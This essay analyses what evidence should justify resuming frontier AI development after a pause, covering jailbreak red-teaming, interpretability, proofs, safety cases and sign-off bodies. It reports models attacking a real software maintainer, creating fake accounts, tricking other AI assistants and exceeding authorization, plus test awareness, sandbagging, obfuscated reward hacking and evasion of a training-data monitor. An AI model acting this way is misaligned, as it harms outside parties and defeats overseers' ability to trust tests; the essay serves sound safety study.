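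The other two conditions are not really about alignment. A model that reliably does what its user intends is more useful to a terrorist, so controls on misuse and theft are necessary even if alignment research succeeds. Finke suggests judging these controls by how well they prevent incidents with current systems. A global project would change how carefully somebody builds a superintelligence, but its existence would not show that anyone knows how to build one safely. Finke also proposes that each government submit a report with its contingency plans for the social problems. This would be easy to verify, but it would prove only that governments had written plans.

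### Surviving a fixed budget of attacks

Finke also sketches three technical conditions, but does not recommend any of them or consider any sufficient alone. In the least demanding, a developer builds a system above a given level of capability, and well-paid testers spend a fixed number of hours trying to make it produce harmful output. The system passes if nobody succeeds.

The idea comes from the 3,000-hour trial mentioned earlier, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers*. (Finke mistakenly credits it to "Zou et al.") The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, guarded a Claude model with classifiers, AI systems that read its inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. They invited 405 people to attack the system, offered up to $15,000, and set ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were looking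 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly every question in a field. In two months, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six with detail similar to the unguarded model's.

One tester at first seemed to have succeeded, because a software error let through up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier flagged the output as harmful. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a success, since the classifier itself had worked. But a real attacker would still have had the answers, so a treaty would have to specify whether such a leak is a failure.

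Anthropic then opened a guarded model to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody got through all eight in the first five days. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. Finke writes that testers beat all ten questions within five days, which gets both numbers slightly wrong.

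The two results are less contradictory than they look. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour, the chance that they find none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). The public found one in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, testers would find none in about 44% of 3,000-hour trials. If testers find none in 3,000 hours, an assessor can rule out with 95% confidence only rates above about one per 1,000 hours. Finke points out that attackers have far more time than that with a deployed model.

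This calculation is rough, because the questions and the participants differed. The public also had an automatic grader that scored their attempts, which Anthropic thinks made the task easier than it would be for a real attacker. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in production it could have fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

Later work repeated the pattern. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further tests of the earlier design, in which testers found four universal jailbreaks (ones that worked on every target question), after an average of 27 hours each. The Anthropic researchers then built better versions. One survived the paid testing program, but experts outside the program broke it with automated tools and a lot of effort. Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final version in more than 1,700 hours, and it refused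 only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. This is real progress, but different attackers might still break the final version, as they did the previous one.

Other testers have found similar weaknesses across the industry. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute could bypass the safeguards of every system it tested, though the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. The research organization FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attacks, but that a reliable jailbreak of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. However, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that someone has found a universal jailbreak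 that gets GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

An assessor would therefore need to know who the testers were, what tools they had and how many hours they spent. A minimum price for a successful attack would probably be a better condition than a minimum number of testing hours. But even a perfect result would only support running the model, and only with respect to misuse. The classifiers sit outside the model and would block a recipe for a nerve agent whether or not the model was aligned. These trials use human attackers, but a misaligned model would itself be the adversary. It is uncertain whether tests can expose a model that hides its aims.

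### A complete account of the model's features

Researchers could also look inside the model. A large neural network consists of hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and nobody can read its goals directly from them. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside these networks, try to break the computation down into features, the distinct concepts a network uses to work out an answer. A coding model might have a feature that becomes active when a program contains a security hole. If researchers could list every feature, say when each one arises and show that together they explain the output, they would know much more about what the model is likely to do. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah and colleagues hope to achieve this. Finke turns their hope into a possible condition, which is that an exhaustive set of intelligible features explains the outputs of a model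 above a set level of capability.

An assessor would have to see the list of features and some evidence that nothing is missing from it. Researchers could use the listed features to predict the model's behavior on new inputs, then measure how much of that behavior the features failed to explain. But the features that matter most for alignment may be active only in rare situations, such as when the model has a chance to act unobserved. A list that explained 99% of ordinary behavior could still omit them. Finke acknowledges that researchers have not agreed on a version of the idea precise enough to serve as a condition. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers could sometimes find and activate individual features, but that no one could say with any certainty why a model had made a particular choice.

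Unlike the attack test, this condition bears directly on alignment, because if the list were complete, a plan to deceive people should show up in it. Finding no such plan would then be good evidence in favor of running the model and letting it do research. But the list describes only one model, and its successor would have different features. Researchers would have to repeat the work for each generation, and they might not have time in a fast self-improvement loop.

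### Proof

The strictest candidate is a mathematical proof that a system meets its safety requirements. Finke takes an agenda by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023) as representative and refers to Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) for a broader overview. Under the agenda, researchers would use interpretability to extract the algorithm that a neural network has learned, write the safety requirements formally, and prove that the algorithm satisfies them. The result would be proof-carrying code, a program that comes with a proof that a computer can check before running the program, so nobody has to trust its author. Such a proof could rule out some kinds of harmful output or cap their probability.

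Finke's version of the condition would require all this for a class of AI systems that delivers a significant fraction of the economic benefit of unrestricted AI. Without that requirement, a developer could prove that a trivial program is safe and declare the condition met.

Finke notes that many AI developers treat provably safe AI as intractable. One part of the problem has become easier, since AI systems can now write very long formal proofs. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely autonomously for 11 days, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But mathematicians already agreed on what that theorem states. For AI, someone would have to define "does not harm people" mathematically and describe how the system's outputs affect the world. A computer could check the proof, but the assessor would still have to judge whether that definition and description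 were right. The extraction step is also unsolved, and it may require something close to a complete account of the model's features.

Proof, if it were possible, would suit the self-improvement loop better than the other candidates. Governments could require every successor to come with its own proof, and computers could check each one quickly, no matter how fast new generations appeared.

### Which evidence bears on which decision

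The table lists the criteria roughly from loosest to strictest. The assignments in the last column are a matter of judgment.

| Criterion | What an assessor would have to see | Decision it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator in place | A staffed department with rules | None directly |
| Public buy-in | Polls or votes | Building superintelligence, as a question of consent |
| Scientific consensus | Agreement within a chosen group of experts | Building superintelligence |
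| Misuse and proliferation controls | Few incidents, little theft of models | Running the present model |
| Global project | A single supervised developer | Building superintelligence, indirectly |
| Track record in alignment research | Solutions that held up for years | Running the present model and using it for AI research; superintelligence only weakly |
| Fixed budget of attacks | No successful attack, or a high price for one | Running the present model |
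| Complete account of features | A list that explains the model's outputs, with nothing important missing | Running that model and using it for AI research |
| Proof | A checked proof of the right requirements | All three, as far as the requirements reach |

Finke encourages AI companies to develop their existing conditions for releasing a model into conditions sufficient for a treaty. This would give negotiators a concrete starting point, but releasing a model mainly means letting customers run it. A company would need further evidence before using the same model to build the next one.

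None of these criteria was designed for deciding whether to let AI do AI research. The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids that decision by halting development before anyone has trained a model that could automate much of the research. Once such a model exists, they argue, limits on training are no longer enough, because the model could discover more efficient algorithms that make up for the restrictions on hardware. Governments would then also have to control how people run models. The AI systems of late 2026 already do a good deal of this research, so a pause agreed now might start in the situation the draft was meant to prevent.

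The main disagreement is over using AI systems to do alignment research, a key focus of Anthropic's alignment science team. If they could do it, a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues have two objections. First, early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while systems capable enough to solve it are also more dangerous. Second, developers would have to know either that the systems are aligned or that they can get useful work out of misaligned ones, which is the aim of AI control. Scher and colleagues consider both unlikely and think it would be hard to justify confidence in either. They grant that the approach might work if companies had a detailed plan and were much more cautious than they are today.

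Some evidence now suggests that current systems are useful for alignment research. Anthropic had Claude autonomously train models to do better on public benchmarks for ten categories of alignment failure, and Claude found fixes for all ten without making the models less capable. This weakens the objection that early systems can't contribute. It does less to address the worry about trusting them, because people had already defined the failures and how to score them, and nobody has a benchmark for whether a superintelligence is aligned.

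Before letting a model do AI research, an assessor would probably want to see that people can check its work about as fast as the model produces it. Anthropic's staff already can't check Claude's code that fast. The assessor would also want evidence that each successor is at least as well aligned as the model that helped build it. That requires a measure of alignment that stays valid from one generation to the next, which researchers don't have yet.

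## How strong the alignment evidence could be

If a model passes every test its developer set, whether that is a good reason to resume depends on how a misaligned model would have done on the same tests. Passing is strong evidence of alignment if a misaligned model would almost certainly have failed, but it is no evidence if a misaligned model would have passed too, however long the testing took.

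### What a pass is worth

Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio. For a passed test, it is the chance that an aligned model passes divided by the chance that a misaligned model passes:

*L* = P(pass, if aligned) / P(pass, if misaligned)

An assessor who has estimated the odds that the model is aligned before the test can multiply them by *L* to get the odds after it.

Take an assessor who thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned in a way nobody has noticed. (The number is only an illustration.) The odds of alignment are then 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. To bring the risk down to 1%, the assessor needs odds of 99 to 1, so the evidence must favor alignment by 99/4, or about 25 to 1. A risk of 0.25% corresponds to odds of 399 to 1, which takes evidence of about 100 to 1. These requirements depend heavily on the starting point:

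| Chance of hidden misalignment at the start | Evidence needed to reach 1% | Evidence needed to reach 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 5 to 1 | 21 to 1 |
| 20% | about 25 to 1 | about 100 to 1 |
| 50% | 99 to 1 | 399 to 1 |

Two governments could therefore agree about every test result and still disagree about whether to resume, because one of them was more worried to begin with.

Now suppose a misaligned model would pass a test half the time. Even if aligned models always pass, *L* is only 2, and one pass lowers the risk from 20% to about 11%. If aligned models sometimes fail, a pass lowers the risk by less.

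The developer could run more tests. If every pass contributed another 2 to 1, five passes would give 32 to 1 and seven would give 128 to 1, enough for the two targets. But this only works if the passes are independent, and they probably aren't, because a model that recognizes one test as a test may well recognize the next. Say that a fraction *s* of misaligned models recognize every test and behave well throughout, while the others pass each test with probability *q*. If aligned models always pass, then after *n* passes

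*L* = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*ⁿ)

As the number of tests grows, *q*ⁿ shrinks towards zero and *L* approaches its upper limit of 1/*s*. If 10% of misaligned models can recognize the tests, the evidence can't get better than 10 to 1, and the estimate of the assessor who started at 20% can't fall below about 2.4%. Reaching 25 to 1 requires *s* to be below 4%, and reaching 100 to 1 requires it to be below 1%. Past a certain point, more tests of the same kind add little, and the developer needs a different kind of test that the same models wouldn't recognize.

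Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, raise the same issue about safety techniques. Developers increasingly rely on defense in depth, or layering several imperfect protections, but this works much less well if all the layers fail under the same conditions.

Self-improvement makes the requirement stricter because each new model needs its own evidence. If each generation had an independent 1% chance of hidden misalignment, the chance that at least one of 20 generations was misaligned would be 18%. At 0.25% per generation, it would be about 5%.

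### The case that companies will fall short

The 0.25% target comes from an AI safety researcher's published argument that companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases. By such a case, the researcher means an auditable argument that a company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe over its lifetime is below roughly 0.25%. The number is a judgment about which risks people would accept. For comparison, about 0.2% of people under 50 die each year in developed countries. The researcher is also sympathetic to a limit of 1%.

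Companies have less than a 20% chance, on this argument, of making such a safety case if they build AI that outperforms top human experts within four years. One obstacle is showing that even the best-resourced state hackers couldn't steal the model. The other is scheming, in which a model deliberately hides its aims from the people testing it. The researcher might lower the probability of scheming to around 3% if the model's design, laboratory experiments and observed behavior all suggested it wasn't scheming, and puts the chance of that at about 15%. The company would then still need evidence of about 13 to 1 against scheming (12 by exact arithmetic).

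In the example above, going from 20% to 3% takes evidence of about 8 to 1. Known methods might provide that with good luck, but the remaining factor of 12 needed to reach 100 to 1 has to come from somewhere else.

One candidate is AI control, meaning monitoring and restrictions that would prevent a catastrophe even if the model were scheming. The researcher sees a 40% chance that companies couldn't make a control argument that reduces the risk by a factor of 10 without becoming hopelessly uncompetitive, and a 25% chance that they couldn't do so even for a factor of 4. A factor of 10 would lower the risk from 3% to 0.3%, still slightly above the target. New methods for reading a model's internals could provide the remaining reduction, but the researcher doesn't expect a breakthrough of that size in four years.

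These estimates all come from one researcher, who concedes that any estimate of scheming depends strongly on one's starting assumptions. The argument also assumes that companies are racing. A company that stopped on its own until it had a high-assurance case would probably have to stop for many years and would lose its place at the frontier, so the researcher expects companies to continue without one. A pause that binds everybody would remove the deadline and the competitive pressure, but the researcher sets that possibility aside. Such a pause would give people more time to look for the missing factor of 12 but wouldn't itself supply it.

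The length of a pause may therefore depend mostly on how much risk governments will accept. If the estimated risk of catastrophe starts at 20%, reducing it to 5% requires evidence that favors safety by only about 5 to 1. The researcher considers safety cases at that level more feasible, though still difficult because of security. However, few governments would want to announce that they had accepted a 5% chance of catastrophe.

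### What tests missed in 2026

It is hard to estimate how often a misaligned model would pass the tests, because nobody has a collection of models known to be scheming. But models sometimes misbehave in the real world, and researchers can then check which tests would have caught them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got such an opportunity by accident. In July 2026 it gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organizations. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake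 accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. AISI (2026) reported that no harm resulted.

To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, went back to the moment before the attack. On long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue with a simulated internet. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer.

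After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. After 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a "DO NOT ATTACK" section to the summary, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This model would have passed a test made up only of questions, but its correct answers gave almost no evidence of what it would do in the middle of a difficult task. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked even though they answered, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the wording. When the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behavior was clear in only three models.

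Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also read the models' written reasoning to see why the models sometimes held back.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
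| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom both count as passes, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked too difficult. Its score may reflect its skill more than its alignment, and a more capable successor with the same inclinations could fail.

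The low scores of the newer Claude models look better, but those models also suspected that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better aligned or better at recognizing tests. GPT-6 Astra might have behaved better if it had thought the targets were real, since in 89% of runs it wrote that the results from its tools were fabricated. All of these scenarios involve hacking, so the rates may not carry over to other kinds of work.

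Written reasoning also understates how often models notice a test. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) reports that when Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of test awareness in 29% of transcripts, while the model mentioned it in about 1%. Suppressing the internal signal made the model misbehave modestly more, so some of its good behavior apparently depended on noticing the test. An assessor therefore can't measure *s* by reading what models write. The 29% isn't an estimate of *s* either, because an aligned model can also notice a test and behave as it would have anyway.

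Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a different way to spoil a test. Developers often monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. In one small training run, a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the reasoning as well. During training, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while mentions of hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11.2% to about 36.4%. In a comparable run without the mistake, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

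If a monitor cleared every solution whose reasoning didn't mention hacking, a clean result at the start of that run would have been at most about 9 to 1 evidence that the solution was honest. By the end, it would have been less than 3 to 1, even though the monitor hadn't changed. Passing an alignment test may similarly become weaker evidence when a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes, because the adjustments can teach the model to pass without making it safer.

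Anthropic tested a defense that comes earlier, the screening of training data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude to corrupt a small experimental model through its training data. The data first had to get past a monitor like the ones Anthropic uses in production, and Claude could practice against the monitor as often as it needed. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behavior in fiction and role-play.

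The result matters for automated AI research, where models could write much of the training data for their successors, although the game was deliberately one-sided and the monitor is only one of several defenses. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the monitor and the attempts are independent, 300 attempts give a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. Whoever assesses such data needs to know how many versions the author tried before submitting the one that passed.

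Investigators sometimes miss problems because they look in the wrong place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases of Claude models breaking into real systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found a fourth case there in August, seven months after it happened. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad. The larger search is much better evidence than the first, mainly because it also found all four known cases.

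Short reviews can also miss concerning behavior. Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing Claude Mythos Preview's alignment before employees began using it more widely as an agent. The most concerning behavior appeared only later, in monitored use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Outside reviewers may see even less. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's own report.

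In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four frontier models as coding assistants in an AI lab and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. Of all these tests, this one is the most relevant to deciding whether to let AI do AI research. However, the strength of this evidence depends on how often a model inclined to sabotage would have refrained during the test, which can't be estimated from a test in which no model commits sabotage. In December, Cawley (2026) reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Assessors should start from a lower probability of misalignment if that reflects better training, but they should lower it by less if the change partly reflects better recognition of tests.

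### The dispute over safety cases

Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post on the AI Futures Project blog, that it may be a mistake to make the pace of AI development depend on safety cases if nobody knows how to show that a powerful model is safe. Under the policy Westover has in mind, a company may deploy a model only after convincing outside auditors that the model won't cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors aren't convinced, the company halts development until it has dealt with their concerns.

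Westover's first objection would apply even if auditors could always tell whether a deployment was dangerous. Spies could steal a company's algorithms and misuse them without the company deploying anything. A company that plans to stop only at the point of danger may also stop too late, like a driver who plans to brake near the edge of a cliff and finds that the brakes work more slowly than expected. And other countries have little reason to believe a company's promise to stop later, whereas slowing down now is credible because the company is already giving up some progress.

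The second objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to make judgments without a principled basis while companies pressed them to approve, and dangerous development would probably continue with the auditors' approval. Westover also worries about favoritism towards particular companies and, more briefly, about safety cases holding up progress for too long.

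As a stopgap, Westover would use rules that take little judgment to apply. For example, a rule could bar companies from using models less than six months old, or models made after January 2026, for AI research, or it could limit how much computing power they use for that research. Meanwhile, companies would improve their security and work on alignment, and governments would try to negotiate an international ban.

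Supporters of conditional pauses have a good reply to the cliff analogy, which is that regulators can set the trigger for a pause well before the cliff. In a version that one supporter set out in 2023, the trigger is what a model can do, not whether it is aligned. Development stops once a model can complete, say, 10 of 12 tasks on the way to copying itself and surviving without human help, and continues only after the developer has shown that the risk won't arise. Waiting for the trigger before pausing gives alignment researchers stronger models to study. It should also be easier to win support for, since most people agree that nobody should build a very dangerous system.

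A conditional pause also changes the default, so that a company stays paused if nobody can make a convincing safety case. Westover's stamp of approval appears only if the auditors give in to pressure. That could well happen, but any rule that eventually requires somebody to approve a model would have the same problem.

Westover's plan also leaves open how strong the evidence must be. The international ban would last until there is "a science of how to safely build powerful AI", and somebody would have to decide when that science was good enough. The six-month lag and the limits on computing power postpone this decision without making it easier. Westover and the supporters of conditional pauses disagree mostly about when to stop, and that disagreement doesn't change how strong the evidence for resuming must be.

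Westover now has the stronger case on when to stop. The 2023 proposal could fail if a model escaped during training or testing, or deliberately did badly on the tests. Its supporter thought both probably required more than human-level ability, and that the chance of either happening before the trigger was negligible. But the Hugging Face attack began with an escape. Models also already do much of the work in AI research, so a capability trigger might have to apply immediately, in which case the two proposals would look much the same.

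### Whether researchers could gather the evidence during a halt

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes three abilities a civilization needs to build advanced AI safely: developing new levels of capability safely (safety progress), tracking and forecasting how dangerous a given development is (risk evaluation), and holding development back when safety requires it (capability restraint). Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

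A pause is capability restraint, and it allows time for safety progress and risk evaluation. Safety progress lowers an assessor's initial probability that a model is misaligned, while risk evaluation makes a misaligned model less likely to pass. If a company succeeded at safety but failed at risk evaluation, it would have an aligned model but no way to prove it. Carlsmith calls halting "red-lighting" and approving further steps "green-lighting". Green-lighting is harder to organize between countries, partly because shared safety evaluations may require them to reveal their algorithms to each other.

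In 2023, Nora Belrose made the best-known argument that a halt would prevent safety progress. Belrose argued that alignment depends on a feedback loop. Researchers build a system, see how it misbehaves, correct it and try again. A pause would break this loop by leaving them with models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align pretty well. Belrose cited the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as a natural experiment. Alignment researchers had nothing like a general AI system to study then, and Belrose considered the theory they produced to be of little use and in places misleading.

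Belrose was right that the field learned a lot from stronger systems. In 2023 nobody could have studied a model that attacks a software maintainer while saying, when asked, that this would be wrong. But that progress also weakens the argument against a pause in 2026, because researchers would now be left with models that are far more capable and misbehave in more interesting ways. A halt today would leave them in a much better position than a halt before 2020 would have. The argument against a pause would still be strong if the most serious problems appear only in systems well beyond today's, as Scher and colleagues expect.

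Researchers seem to have years of alignment work to do on existing models. In an interview summarized by Zershaaneh Qureshi, the alignment researcher Owain Evans describes a subtle failure that researchers can work on without a stronger model. When asked how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, Claude gave lower estimates if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. Claude didn't disclose the bias.

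Researchers can make measurable progress on such failures too. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which AI systems found training methods that reduced ten kinds of failure. Anthropic cautions that such tests are only proxies for real misalignment, and that nobody checked whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. A pause would give researchers time to test whether they do.

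Lermen's paper suggests that stopping capability research could also let the people checking it at least stop falling further behind. Automation speeds up capability research more than alignment research, because a program can score code or mathematics but not honesty. Automated research also produces more text than people can read. Lermen estimates that 10,000 AI researchers would write around a trillion tokens a day, while 1,000 people reading full time could get through about 100 million words.

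Risk evaluation may benefit most from a halt. Researchers can deliberately train misaligned models, usually called model organisms, hide them among ordinary ones and see whether the tests catch them. This directly measures how often a misaligned model passes. If the tests catch all of 74 independently made model organisms, an assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 4% of such models would pass. That is enough for evidence of 25 to 1, as long as ordinary models reliably pass. Evidence of 100 to 1 would require catching all of 299. Producing that many would mostly take time and money, and researchers could do it with existing models.

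The weak point is the phrase "such models". A model that researchers trained to misbehave may be easier to catch than one that became misaligned on its own and learned to hide it, and realistic test subjects are hard to build, according to the argument about high-assurance safety cases. The tests would also have to work on the next generation, which a halt prevents anyone from building. Researchers could partly get around this by designing tests on models from 2025 and trying them on models from 2026. AISI's results suggest they might find that a simulation convincing enough for one generation is useless two releases later. The share of runs in which a model wrote that its tools were fabricating results was below 10% for GPT-5.5, 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 89% for GPT-6 Astra.

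## Who would decide that progress may resume

No available test can prove that a powerful model is aligned, so somebody has to decide when the evidence is good enough. Sign-off is the formal decision that it is, made by a named body under a stated voting rule. That body could be the developer, an outside auditor, a national regulator or a group of states. They differ in what evidence they can see, what they gain from approving or refusing, and who can overrule them.

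*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines most of these options. In its scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops training it, other developers stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes after reaching a safety threshold. Who decides that they have reached it depends on the version of the scheme. Developers decide individually if pausing is voluntary, and jointly if they have signed a contract with each other. The other two versions give the decision to an auditor hired by all the developers, or to a regulator acting on an auditor's recommendation. Alaga and Schuett thought the shared auditor was the most promising compromise between what would be good for society and what developers might accept.

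One proposal would set the safety threshold higher than the danger threshold, so that a model would have to pass harder and more varied tests to end a pause than the ones that triggered it. The proposal doesn't define either threshold and predicts that whoever makes the decision will need discretion, so the choice of judge matters a great deal.

### The developer

A developer can see more than any other judge because it has the model, the training data, the logs of internal use and the people who built the system. It also gains the most from a decision to resume. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) asked whether the industry should police itself at a time when Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf wanted people to take the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, just seriously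 enough to stop entrusting him with so much power.

Since a 2024 summit in Seoul, 12 AI companies have published safety frameworks, which set out their own rules for recognizing and handling dangerous models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

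The standard behind these scores calls for a company to commit to pausing if its safeguards fall short of what its model's capabilities require, and to resuming only when they are sufficient. Most companies committed to less, using phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". It was also unclear who had the final decision or a veto, and a company that hasn't said who can order a pause is unlikely to have said who can end it. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, so standards could slip across the industry without any company breaking its own rules. The scores cover companies' written policies, not their conduct, and companies have had a year to revise those policies.

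Outsiders have little power to enforce these frameworks. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has an explicit rule for the self-improvement threshold. A model reaches the "Critical" level of AI self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it speeds up progress so much that a jump like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development "until we have specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard".

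*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes this rule for triggering too late. If "several months" means six, OpenAI would make 30 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace while waiting to see whether the speedup lasted, or about three years' worth including the run-up. The post also objects that OpenAI certifies itself. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI listed outside evaluators for biological risk, cybersecurity and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), but none for self-improvement. It also hasn't defined a generational improvement precisely enough for anyone else to measure one.

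OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another company releases a comparable model without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must publicly acknowledge the change and conclude that the overall risk won't meaningfully increase. It must also remain more protective than the competitor. A competitor's release could therefore lead OpenAI to end a pause.

The biggest gap in the conditions for resuming, which the post mentions only in passing, is that OpenAI has never defined which safeguards would meet the Critical standard. Read literally, the rule might even allow OpenAI to restart once it had specified suitable safeguards, even if it hadn't shown that they worked. The post proposes a more concrete trigger, under which developers would halt once an independent body found that models could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person two months. That would be easier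 to check, but it wouldn't help determine when to restart, because the model would be just as capable at the end of the pause as at the beginning.

*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, in the weeks before Amodei's November essay, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The company has continued to develop models, with the training delay and the 14-day waiting period described earlier. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers against misuse improve, and it will decide when they have improved enough.

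### GPT-6.1 Astra

On Friday, September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites, and hours later it paused training of its latest models. This was one of two decisions to stop that it made within four days, and it had also halted development in July after the Hugging Face attack. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes OpenAI as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. This condition left the decision to OpenAI, which didn't say which safeguards it meant.

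On the following Monday, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what it was authorized to do and one of how it reported its own actions.

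OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 shows that a developer can scrap a model even when doing so goes against its short-term interests. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the decision came a day before the company's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks later. Its September disclosures contain little about how the two models differ. It planned to keep GPT-6.1 Astra's base model, the network produced by the first and largest stage of training, and to work on the failings that had stopped the release. If it followed that plan, the two models share a base and differ in their later training.

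There are some signs that the improvement is real. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases, which suggests that it didn't relax its standards. The December finding that the newest OpenAI models cheat much less on complex tasks is also encouraging. But OpenAI was vague about what would count as fixed, though it had been fairly specific about why it stopped. To check the restart, an outsider would need both models' scores on the two evaluations, the score OpenAI required, and an explanation of which training changes produced the improvement. Without these, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI spent the seven weeks fixing the problem thoroughly or adjusting the model until it passed.

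The bar may also have been set relative to the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in about a third of AISI's simulated runs. Rejecting a model that does worse than its predecessor is sensible, but a successor could do clearly better than Astra and still be dangerous.

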